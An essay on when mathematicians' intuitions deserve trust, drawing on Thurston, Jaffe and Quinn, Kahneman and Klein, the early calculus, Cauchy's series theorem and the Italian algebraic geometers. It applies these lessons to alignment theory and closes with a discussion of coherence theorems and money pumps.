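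Such pictures can mislead. Earlier mathematicians would have said that every continuous curve obviously has a tangent, but some continuous curves don't. Poincaré explained the mistake by pointing out that people cannot picture a line without width. They picture a thin band instead, and can always imagine a straight band slightly overlapping a curved one without crossing it. Their intuition came from lines they could draw or imagine, and it failed for curves too strange to picture.

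Poincaré also noticed that when mathematicians replace a vague idea with an exact definition, they can prove that anything meeting the definition has some property, but only experience can show whether a real object meets it. Philosophers complained that this merely moved the difficulty elsewhere. Poincaré replied that it divided the difficulty in two, which he considered a great advance. For a theory of agents, the two parts are the truth claim and the applicability claim, and a proof can check a theorist's intuition only about the truth claim.

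### Thurston's two fields

The American topologist William Thurston was interested in how mathematicians pass on their intuitions. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), he argued that their real product is human understanding, which exists mainly in the minds of the people working on a topic. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, but the same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which other specialists may need days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and notice where the listener is lost, whereas on paper they translate their ideas into symbols that the reader has to try to translate back.

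Thurston's first subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field. They advised one another not to go into it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He thought the field still had good questions, but that his papers had put people off because they were full of cryptic remarks and he had written them for readers with background that few had. He had also supposed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

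He went about his next subject differently. Over several years he developed an intuition for three-dimensional spaces and came to believe that all of them can be cut into pieces that, roughly speaking, have a regular geometry. This became known as the geometrization conjecture, and two or three years later he proved it for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds. The idea went against 30 years of trends in topology, and topologists took a while to understand what it meant and why it was relevant. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis would have needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true of other parts.

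Thurston therefore concentrated on teaching people how he thought. He sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, leaving some for others. Readers told him the notes were beautiful but their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. Quite a few mathematicians eventually learned to work with his ideas, and some found other proofs of his theorem. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in the early 2000s.

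Thurston's proof for Haken manifolds is an example of an unwritten reason, because he said he could always supply details when someone asked. His belief in the full geometrization conjecture was closer to a tacit intuition, although special cases and a lot of computer evidence supported it.

These are Thurston's own recollections, and he wrote them partly to defend himself. Still, they are a good reason not to dismiss theorists just because they explain themselves badly on paper. But they should give alignment theorists only limited reassurance. A mathematician who had learned Thurston's way of thinking could try it on a new problem and see whether the proof worked. Someone who spends years learning to think like an agent foundations researcher can test the mathematics in the same way, but will probably also absorb the researcher's sense of what matters, and there is no such test for that.

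### Labels for unproved work

Thurston was replying to the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used geometrization as a cautionary tale. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), they wrote that Thurston had delivered a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and had never fully published the proof. They thought his claim became a roadblock for many investigators.

They accepted speculation but thought it did damage when people presented it as established. They compared proofs in mathematics to experiments in physics. Without proofs, speculation goes astray, and readers cannot tell which results are safe to build on. If the speculator has already taken full credit, others have little reason to do the hard work of proving the claim.

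In 1973 Dobrushin and Minlos announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe and two colleagues had been working towards. After two years without a sign of a proof, Jaffe's group took up the problem again and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn's remedy was "truth in advertising". They wanted mathematicians who publish speculative work to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally to put a word such as "speculative" in the title. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever proves the result.

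In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah agreed with Jaffe and Quinn that people should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he found their article's tone "too authoritarian". He thought that new fields need a period of dubious reasoning, and that ideas can deserve more credit than proofs. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his own theory of harmonic forms was faulty and better analysts had to supply correct ones, but Hodge kept the credit. In his reply, Benoit Mandelbrot, known for his work on fractals, accused Jaffe and Quinn of proposing a "police state". He recalled that Paul Lévy left many startling results incompletely proved, and that French mathematicians were still keeping Lévy from teaching probability when he was 71.

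Albert Schwarz liked the idea of labels but wanted more of them. In 1987 he conjectured that a recently discovered way of distinguishing knots could be derived from quantum field theory, and a year later Edward Witten gave a heuristic proof. Jaffe and Quinn would call both contributions conjectures, although Witten's went much further.

The historian Jeremy Gray raised what seems the most serious difficulty, which is that authors can label their uncertain results only if they know which ones are uncertain. As far as Gray knew, everyone in the cautionary tales had done their best to publish correct statements. If an author is convinced by an insight that has not yet yielded definitions and lemmas, and the referee shares that insight, both will want to present the paper as rigorous. Foliations are also a problem for the proposal, because mathematicians left that field in response to theorems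 Thurston had proved, and better labels would not have kept them in it.

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, answered that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be very careful about generalising from his own experience, since most mathematicians rely on the literature. Thurston had mentioned Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe because of its high-level ideas. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The experts had been too optimistic about the proof, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994, but they were right that the theorem was true.

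Labels could help in alignment theory, where a paper may prove a theorem and then assert in one confident sentence that it matters for advanced AI. Readers should not trust that claim as much as the proof. But Gray's difficulty applies here too, because the author may not realise that the claim needs a label.

### The conditions for trusting an expert

Kahneman and Klein approached intuition from opposite directions. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions by thinking of a single plan and running through it in their heads. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure of them.

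Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable regularities, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses broadly meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the price would already reflect it.

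Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and appeared to be right.

Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions with real expertise, which includes mathematicians. But they consider it normal for people to be expert in one part of their work and not in another, which they call fractionated expertise. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated statisticians, including two textbook authors, what sample sizes they would use in various situations. The statisticians knew the relevant rules, but they chose badly because they followed their intuitions, which their training had not made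 reliable even in their own subject.

### Where the feedback stops

Suppose Asha judges that a lemma is true, that a famous conjecture is true, and that a certain problem matters for AI systems that do not exist yet. She may feel equally sure of all three judgments.

She gets excellent feedback on lemmas, often within days, because she can try small cases, look for a counterexample, attempt a proof or ask a colleague. If she settles two a week, she will have about a thousand answers after ten years. The regularities she learns from are also stable, because a true lemma stays true. Her intuition about lemmas therefore deserves a good deal of trust, at least in areas where she has practised.

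Famous conjectures belong to the same stable environment, but answers are rare and slow to arrive. Max Dehn's 1910 proof of a basic lemma about three-dimensional spaces contained an error, and nobody found a correct proof until 1957. Poincaré got an answer sooner. He announced a way to recognise the three-dimensional sphere in 1900 and published a counterexample to it himself in 1904, as Morris Hirsch recalls in his reply to Jaffe and Quinn.

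Over a career, Asha might see answers to five conjectures about which she had firm views. Judging four of them correctly would be only weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well with probability 6/32, or about 19%. For 16 correct out of 20, the same success rate, that probability falls to about 0.6%. And if most famous conjectures turn out to be true, anyone could do well by always answering "true". She can check some special cases and consequences sooner, so her skill with lemmas should partly carry over.

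She can't check her judgement about future AI against known answers, because nobody has built those systems and then found out which theory would have helped. She can test the truth claim by proving things, and she learns a little about tractability whenever a problem takes longer than she expected. She can study today's systems to judge applicability, but they are informative only if future systems resemble them in the relevant ways, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will. She can learn very little about necessity until other research has had time to succeed or fail.

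The development of AI may not even be regular enough for anyone to learn to predict it. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task was impossible. AI may be easier to forecast than politics, but Asha's feel for lemmas is not evidence that it is.

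She could still be right, but her confidence shouldn't count for much beyond the reasons she can state. The same goes for Bruno if he has a strong hunch that her theorem will never matter, because he hasn't seen the future systems either. He gets fast feedback when he measures today's networks, which may make him feel he has a good sense of later ones. Kahneman and Klein would recognise this as a common source of overconfidence.

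### How mathematicians judge importance

A theorist could object that mathematicians are good at judging importance as well as truth. David Hilbert's list of problems influenced mathematics throughout the twentieth century, and André Weil's conjectures led to major achievements in modern algebraic geometry. Neither man could have proved in advance that his questions were the right ones to work on.

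Mathematicians get feedback on whether a problem is important. Jaffe and Quinn remarked that conjectures are "filtered by the interest they inspire", and a mathematician can often find out within a few years whether other people take up a problem and whether the methods help elsewhere. In his reply to them, Armand Borel wrote that Hermann Weyl was very worried in the late 1940s by the trend towards abstraction in mathematics. Weyl told a colleague "I take it all back" around 1952, after a burst of results from French mathematicians.

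Mathematicians' interest in a problem is an imperfect guide to its importance. Thurston thought that mathematicians tend to follow fads, partly because most don't like to be lonely, and people left foliations while there was still plenty to do. But in pure mathematics, judging whether a problem is important is at least close to judging whether other mathematicians will find it interesting. If a problem leads many of them to a new understanding, it was important by their own standards.

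An alignment problem could fascinate theorists for a generation without making any AI system safer. Their interest might even mislead them, as the physician's examinations misled him. If a respected theorist calls a problem important, talented people will work on it and prove good theorems, and their work will then look like evidence that the theorist was right.

The argument over catastrophe theory raised a similar question. René Thom built the theory on his mathematics of singularities and proposed it as an explanation of forms in nature. Jaffe and Quinn described its popular applications, many of them by Christopher Zeeman, as controversial. Zeeman replied that there had been hundreds of successful applications and that the controversy was short-lived, partly because the underlying mathematics was rigorous. But rigour does not show that a theory fits what it is applied to, since a correct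 theorem can be about the wrong thing. Zeeman's better argument was that experimenters had later confirmed several of his scientific predictions. Thom complained that papers applying such ideas outside physics went practically unread, because professional mathematicians saw no need for them and people in the other field could not follow the mathematics.

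## How exact definitions ended disputes in calculus and algebraic geometry

Thurston's colleagues could eventually check his theorem because they agreed with him about what a proof had to show. Mathematicians lacked that agreement in the early calculus, and again in twentieth-century algebraic geometry. They worked with ideas nobody had defined, so when their intuitions conflicted, they could not find out who was wrong.

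An episode of this kind is a rigour crisis. At first, people accept results on intuition, and most of the results are true. Then somebody finds a case or a step that good mathematicians disagree about. The crisis ends when somebody finds a definition exact enough for both sides to check each step themselves.

Checking a proof step by step helps because it turns a general doubt into a specific one. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, borrow the philosopher Easwaran's idea that a proof should contain enough detail for anyone who finds a counterexample to the theorem to find the faulty step. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it. Eleven years later Percy Heawood pointed out arrangements that Kempe had overlooked. Nobody objected, and Heawood did not have to persuade anyone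 that his intuition about maps was better than Kempe's.

Mathematicians rarely write out every step of a proof. According to Wagner, whom De Toffoli and Fontanari quote, they add detail only as far as a particular dispute requires. Wagner compares complete detail to a court of appeal, which few people use but which affects how everyone else settles their disputes. In a rigour crisis, mathematicians cannot resort to complete detail, because the argument is about something they have not defined.

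### Dividing by o and then dropping it

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century as a way to find rates of change, among other things. To find how fast x² grows as x grows, one of Newton's followers would increase x by a small amount o and reason like this:

1. x² becomes (x + o)² = x² + 2xo + o².
2. The increase is therefore 2xo + o².
3. Dividing by o gives 2x + o.
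4. Letting o vanish leaves 2x.

The answer is right, and the method gave right answers to much harder problems. But the Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *The Analyst* (1734), objected to the reasoning. Step 3 divides by o, so o cannot be zero. Step 4 then treats the leftover o as zero. If o is zero, x never increased and there was nothing to divide. Berkeley mocked the vanishing increments as "the Ghosts of departed Quantities" and stated the rule he thought the method broke: "An Hypothesis being destroyed, no consequence of such Hypothesis to be retained."

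Berkeley accepted that the answers were true, and in *The Analyst* he worked through x² himself in terms of areas. He argued that mathematicians made two mistakes that cancelled out, so they reached the truth without knowing how. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician" and argued that people who accepted such mysteries in mathematics had no grounds to object to religious ones.

He also caught Newton in something that looks like a trick. Newton needed the increase in the area of a rectangle with sides A and B when the sides grow by a and b. The direct calculation gives

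(A + a)(B + b) − AB = aB + bA + ab,

but Newton wanted the answer without ab. So he began with both sides half an increment short and finished with both half an increment over:

(A + a/2)(B + b/2) − (A − a/2)(B − b/2) = aB + bA.

The algebra is correct, but the second line measures a different increase. If the sides are 3 and 5 and both grow by 0.2, the area grows by 1.64, whereas Newton's method gives 1.6. Berkeley did not accept that the difference was too small to matter, because Newton had written that mathematicians must not neglect even the smallest errors. Berkeley thought Newton's disciples had learned to "confound the usefulness of a Rule with the certainty of a Truth".

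Newton's answer was that he meant the ratio of the increments as they vanish, not before or after. This is close to the modern idea, but it didn't help anyone check step 4, because Newton gave no test for whether a number was that ratio.

In the nineteenth century Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass supplied one by basing calculus on limits. In modern wording, the derivative of a function f at x is the number L such that, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 for which

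|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ.

For x², the fraction equals 2x + h, which differs from 2x by |h|. If a critic demands an error below 0.001, any nonzero h with |h| < 0.001 works, and in general one can take δ = ε. So L is 2x. Berkeley could have checked every step and seen that h is never set to zero, because the condition 0 < |h| forbids it.

### Infinitesimals come back

The limit definition did away with infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities that Leibniz's followers had used where Newton's followers used vanishing increments. For a long time nobody could justify infinitesimals rigorously. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, quote the mathematician Felix Klein, who observed in 1908 that a theory of infinitesimals had existed alongside the official one for centuries. Klein did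 not rule out progress, but he thought nobody attempting it had achieved "anything positive".

Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals an exact definition in the 1960s. He constructed a larger number system that contains the real numbers and also infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. If dx is an infinitesimal, dividing the change in x² by dx gives 2x + dx. Robinson then applied a separate operation, taking the "standard part", which rounds a finite number in the larger system to the real number infinitely close to it. The standard part of 2x + dx is 2x. The division is legitimate because dx is never zero, and the rounding is a defined operation with its own rules.

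According to *In search of continuity* (2011), Robinson claimed to have vindicated Leibniz. Some historians think Leibniz hardly needed vindicating. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) argues that Berkeley misunderstood Leibniz, who did not treat the increment as zero. Leibniz discarded it under a rule he called the transcendental law of homogeneity, which plays much the same part as Robinson's rounding. *Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) is harsher on Berkeley and attributes his criticisms to philosophical blunders.

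This defence is fair to Leibniz but goes a little too far. A rule for discarding terms can be clear and still lead to contradictions, and before Robinson nobody had shown that numbers obeying the rules existed. Berkeley had found a real gap in the argument, which Leibniz rightly believed could be filled. An intuition can survive a rigour crisis even if the people who had it could not defend it and mathematicians then did without it for generations.

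Robinson did not persuade everyone to use infinitesimals. Bascelli and colleagues list Errett Bishop and Alain Connes among the prominent mathematicians who criticised his approach, and *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* links Bishop's attack to his wider opposition to classical logic. But even when people disagree about how calculus should be done, they no longer doubt results such as the derivative of x².

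### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

In 1821 Cauchy himself published a theorem that caused a smaller crisis. It concerned series, which are sums with infinitely many terms. A series converges if its running totals settle down to some number. Cauchy stated that if the terms are continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) and the series converges, then the sum is continuous too. This seems obvious, because adding two continuous functions gives a continuous function, and so does adding a million.

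Five years later the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His example was

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − (sin 4x)/4 + ...

Every term is continuous, and the series converges for every x. When x lies between −π and π, the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x rises towards π. But at π every term is zero, so the sum is 0, and just beyond π the sum is close to −π/2. The graph is a row of sloping line segments with a jump between one and the next.

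The obvious argument must therefore contain a mistake, and the running totals show where it is. The table gives the approximate error that remains after adding a given number of terms, at three points just below π.

| Distance below π | After 100 terms | After 1,000 terms | After 10,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.47 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 0.62 |

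Along each row the error shrinks because the series converges at that point. But after any number of terms, the error is still large at some points closer to π. In the late 1840s George Stokes and Philipp Seidel independently identified this kind of slow convergence as the cause of the problem.

Let rₙ(x) be the error at x after n terms. A series converges *pointwise* if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is a number N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N. It converges *uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, there is a number N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and every x. The definitions differ only in where "every x" appears, which determines whether N can depend on x. Abel's series does not converge uniformly because, when ε is small, no single N works for every x.

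Uniform convergence makes the proof work. To show that the sum s is continuous at x, choose n so large that the error is below ε/3 everywhere. The running total sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions, so it changes by less than ε/3 if one moves from x to a close enough point y. Then

|s(y) − s(x)| ≤ |rₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x)| < ε.

Under pointwise convergence, the proof fails at the error |rₙ(y)|. Adding more terms can make this error small, but the new running total may be steeper, so y has to move closer to x, where the error may be large again. Abel's example can be used to find the faulty step directly, as Easwaran's rule requires.

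Cauchy's single sentence had covered two claims, a true one about uniform convergence and a false one about pointwise convergence. People who had argued about "the" theorem could now agree on both. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) cites another possible repair, Robinson's result that the theorem also holds if the running totals are equicontinuous. This means, roughly, that the same degree of closeness between x and y is enough to keep every running total's values at those points close.

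### What Cauchy meant

Mathematicians have agreed about the theorem since the nineteenth century, but historians still argue about what Cauchy meant by it. He did not return to the subject until 1853, when he published a new version in which the sum of the terms from one very late point in the series to another must "always" become infinitely small. He tested this on

sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + ...,

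which is Abel's series with π − x in place of x, though he did not mention Abel. He set x = 1/n, with n very large, and found that the error after n terms was about 0.62. (This is the diagonal of the table above.) Since 0.62 is not infinitely small, the series did not meet his condition and was not an exception.

Many historians have concluded that Cauchy had added uniform convergence. Bascelli and colleagues think this describes his work in terms he did not use. The modern definition depends on the order of "for every" and "there is", and his paper does not alternate the two. If Cauchy's "always" had meant "for every ordinary number x", it would have added nothing, because the 1821 theorem already required convergence at all of those. Bascelli and colleagues think the word extended the requirement to infinitesimal values of x, such as 1/n when n is infinite. On this reading, Cauchy's condition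 implies uniform convergence, but he strengthened the requirement by enlarging the set of values x can take.

The use of x = 1/n is good evidence for their reading of the 1853 paper, but it does not show what Cauchy had in mind in 1821. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) treats the whole controversy as a question of which kind of convergence he meant then. Abel assumed the weaker kind, and Cauchy may have assumed the stronger one all along without saying so. Bascelli and colleagues leave open whether he changed his theorem or only clarified it.

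An exact definition can therefore settle whether a claim is true without settling whether it is the claim somebody originally had in mind. This could easily happen in alignment theory. If someone defined "agent" precisely and refuted a conjecture about agents, the conjecture's supporters could accept the refutation but reply, perhaps correctly, that they had meant something else.

### The little dog on the windowsill

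Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations describe, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. By the late nineteenth century they understood curves well, but surfaces were much harder. Over the next few decades, a group of Italian mathematicians led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi developed a systematic theory of surfaces.

The Italian algebraic geometer Castelnuovo and his colleagues worked almost like naturalists. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes his description of their method. They sorted imaginary models of surfaces into two display cases, one for those that behaved like curves and one for the exceptions. They studied the models until they could guess properties that both groups shared, then tested the guesses on new models. They looked for a proof only if a guess survived.

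Enriques sometimes felt no need for a proof. He and his student Fabio Conforto had tried in vain to prove a certain statement, and Conforto told him on a walk that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a windowsill and said that, to him, Conforto might as well be saying he couldn't see the dog. Conforto still couldn't see why the statement was true, but they put it in their book anyway. He later wrote that it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

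The school's longest dispute was over what its members called the Fundamental Theorem of Algebraic Surfaces. There are two natural ways to calculate a surface's genus, a number that helps classify it, and for some surfaces they give different answers. According to the theorem, the difference equals the dimension of a space that describes how curves on the surface can vary. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. Mathematicians accepted both until 1921, when Severi noticed that they relied on an assumption nobody had justified.

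Henri Poincaré had already proved the theorem in 1910 with methods from calculus, but Enriques and Severi wanted a proof from within geometry. Each published an attempt in 1942, and both were wrong. Enriques wrote privately in 1945 that an earlier argument of his was "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete". Severi announced in 1947 that he had succeeded after 43 years, at least for one class of curves. The proof he probably had in mind depended on a principle, and he later said it "seems natural to suppose" that this principle always holds.

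The difficulty lay in the idea of curves "infinitely close" to a given curve. Enriques could find all the infinitely close curves he needed, but he also had to show that they were the beginning of a real movement of the curve across the surface. A simpler case shows how this can fail. The line y = 0 and the parabola y = x² touch only at the origin. At a tiny distance t along the line, the point (t, 0) misses the parabola by only t². Anyone who ignores t² will conclude that the two curves share a second point infinitely close to the origin, though no real second point exists.

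Enriques understood this and, in a 1936 paper, illustrated the danger with surfaces that touch along a curve. He tried to avoid it by finding infinitely close curves of second, third and higher order. But he had no clear definition of these curves and was unsure which arguments about them were permissible, as Mumford (2011) explains in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*. At one point he assumed that a construction for ordinary curves would also work for infinitely close ones, yet he called the proof "fully rigorous". Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book after his death, wrote that the argument had many gaps but contained ideas from which somebody might build a theory.

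### Severi and the rebuilding

Enriques's proofs often had gaps, but his conclusions were mostly sound. In an email headed *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, Mumford (1994) wrote that, as far as he knew, Enriques had never published anything false, and that he openly admitted when a proof did not cover every case. Severi began with brilliant and correct discoveries, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books that Mumford called "full of garbage". In 1946, for example, Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes (a kind of sharp point), but Wolf Barth later found one with 65.

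Severi also had the power to make people accept his results. He was the only mathematician in Italy's national academy under Fascism, and he founded and ran the country's institute for advanced mathematics. According to De Toffoli and Fontanari, this made it harder for Italian mathematicians to correct one another. Mathematicians elsewhere no longer knew which results they could rely on. By then the school's defenders and critics could settle little by argument because they disagreed on what counted as a proof.

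Other people had already begun to rebuild the subject from algebra. *The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry* (Dieudonné, 2018) traces this work from German algebraists around 1920, including Max Noether's daughter Emmy, to Bartel van der Waerden, Oscar Zariski and André Weil. Weil's *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) gave geometers secure definitions for about fifteen years. But *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015) argues that Weil and van der Waerden had stayed too close to the Italian ideas, and that the subject needed a complete renovation.

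Alexander Grothendieck carried it out around 1960 with his theory of schemes, which gave infinitely close points an exact meaning and let geometers calculate with what Enriques had had to picture. The parabola example uses a quantity t that is not zero but whose square is zero. The point (t, 0) then satisfies both equations, so the two curves share an infinitely close point of the first order. The test for the second order requires only that t³ = 0. Now t² is not zero and the point fails the parabola's equation, so the curves do not share an infinitely close point of the second order.

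In 1966, Mumford used Grothendieck's theory to give a full account of the Fundamental Theorem, which he said had been the subject of an "endless and depressing controversy". As a student, he had assumed that the Italians were irrevocably stuck, but when he studied the 1936 paper decades later, he concluded that Enriques had a nearly complete proof and had anticipated Grothendieck's main idea. He compared Enriques's level of rigour to that of Leibniz.

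The new definitions also showed where the intuition stopped working. Zariski and Weil had extended geometry to number systems of finite characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself a certain number of times gives zero. The Fundamental Theorem is false there. One way to repair Enriques's argument uses a power series that requires division by 2, 6, 24 and so on, and in these systems some of those divisors are zero. Enriques had no reason to notice that he was relying on these divisions, because they were always possible for the surfaces he studied.

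### What made the definitions work

In each case the two sides agreed about particular examples before they agreed about any definition. Berkeley and the Newtonians both thought the derivative of x² was 2x. Cauchy accepted that a series like Abel's had a sum with jumps, and argued only about whether his theorem covered it. Enriques and Severi knew from Poincaré what they were trying to prove. Anyone could therefore test a proposed definition on cases where both sides already agreed on the answer.

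Theorists of agency have fewer such cases. Alex Altair and his anonymous critic disagreed about whether humans and today's language models are good examples of what Altair wants to define. If his definition fitted neither, the critic would count this against it, whereas Altair might say that it describes more powerful agents that don't exist yet. They would first need to agree on a few examples. These can be simple, since calculus made much progress with examples like x².

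A definition also needs people who will use it. Jaffe and Quinn note that mathematicians brought rigour into analysis over the objections of some theorists, but in time to prevent serious damage. The Italian school, they say, collapsed. The change of standards in geometry was harsh. At a congress in Amsterdam in 1954, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi so often that he could not finish his talk.

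Modern standards of proof do not guarantee agreement either. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, using a large body of theory he had developed himself. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified a step that they thought failed. This did not settle the dispute, because Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory so much that it was no longer his. De Toffoli and Fontanari point out that more detail would not have helped at that stage, because the two sides disagreed about whether the simplified version was faithful to the original.

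Even a willing community may need a long time to resolve such problems. Almost a century passed between Berkeley's attack and Cauchy's textbook, and Weierstrass's work came later. Stokes and Seidel explained Abel's exception about a quarter of a century after he raised it. More than fifty years separated Enriques's first proof of the Fundamental Theorem from a satisfactory algebraic one.

All these disputes were about whether something was true or whether an argument proved it. Settling a dispute about whether surfaces deserved the effort would have required what Enriques called "large-scale logic", an understanding of how a whole theory fits together. He distinguished this from "small-scale logic", the close analysis of each step. He complained that teachers cared too much about small-scale logic and presented every theorem as equally important, when some are valuable only as links in a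 chain. Exact definitions greatly improve small-scale logic, but they do not show which theorems matter in their own right.

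## Alignment theorems whose relevance stayed in dispute

Hardly anyone doubts the proofs of the best-known alignment theorems, but people have argued for years about what those theorems have to do with AI. The argument has sometimes progressed, because writing out a proof made people notice an assumption they had been relying on.

### Money pumps

Many alignment researchers have believed that a sufficiently capable agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the choice makes each outcome. These researchers reasoned that an agent choosing in any other way would sometimes throw away things it values, which a capable agent wouldn't do.

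Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. Starting with coffee, it pays a penny to swap the coffee for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for tea, and a third to swap the tea for coffee. It now has coffee again and three fewer pennies. A trader can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent has no money left.

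Writers on AI risk often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cited and concluded that no one had proved this.

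The most famous of the cited theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. An agent's preferences fit some expected-utility calculation if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
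- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when it would get the same Z otherwise, and likewise for any other chance above zero and below 100%.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem is not about losses. To connect it with money pumps, someone would have to show that an agent which breaks any of the four conditions can be money-pumped. The drinks example only rules out circular preferences. Another cited result, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but its proof assumes completeness and transitivity.

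### An agent with a gap in its preferences

Thornley distinguishes two ways to have no preference between options: indifference, and what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Suppose Asha has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year from either employer would decide the matter. If the jobs differ so much that the extra money wouldn't decide it, she has a preferential gap. Completeness looks harmless because she has to choose something either way.

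Asha prefers the Lisbon job to the same job with $1,000 less pay, but she has no preference between the Oslo job and either version of the Lisbon job. No utility function can describe these preferences. Having no preference would require the Oslo job to have the same utility as each version of the Lisbon job, so the two versions would have equal utility, although she prefers the better-paid one.

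A recruiter might try to exploit Asha, who holds the offer of L, by suggesting she swap it for O. She doesn't prefer L to O, so she may agree. The recruiter then suggests swapping O for L⁻, and she may agree to that too. If she does, she has given up $1,000 a year for nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed a money pump of this kind in 1997.

Asha's preferences do not force her to accept both swaps, though. She can refuse any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up L for O, she follows this rule by refusing L⁻ and keeping the Oslo job. This goes against none of her preferences, because she never preferred L⁻ to O.

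Thornley argued that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from later trades to earlier ones, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A to choose between B and C. It would do so only if at least one of them is not worse than A. The rule could cause trouble only by forbidding one of them, say B, when the agent prefers B to C. But the rule forbids B only if B is worse than A. C is worse than B, so it would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned A down.

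People had relied on completeness without stating it, just as Cauchy had relied on uniform convergence in his theorem about series. Once Thornley stated the assumption, anyone could look for an agent that violated it.

### What the replies conceded

Rohin Shah, one of the critics of HRAD, objected to Thornley's title and answered it with a small coherence theorem of his own. The theorem uses a function that gives the price an agent would pay to move from one possible world to another, where a negative price means that someone would have to pay the agent. If no round trip costs the agent money overall, its preferences cannot be circular. Under that condition, if the agent would pay $2 to move from world 1 to world 2 and $3 to move on to world 3, someone must pay it at least $5 to go back to world 1.

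Shah pointed out that his theorem assumes completeness without listing it as a condition, because its function gives a price for every pair of worlds. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but said it only ruled out circular preferences, which is much weaker than showing that an agent maximises expected utility. After a few exchanges they agreed about all the mathematics, but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left out an assumption when they described the mathematics in English. Shah said he was less interested in that question.

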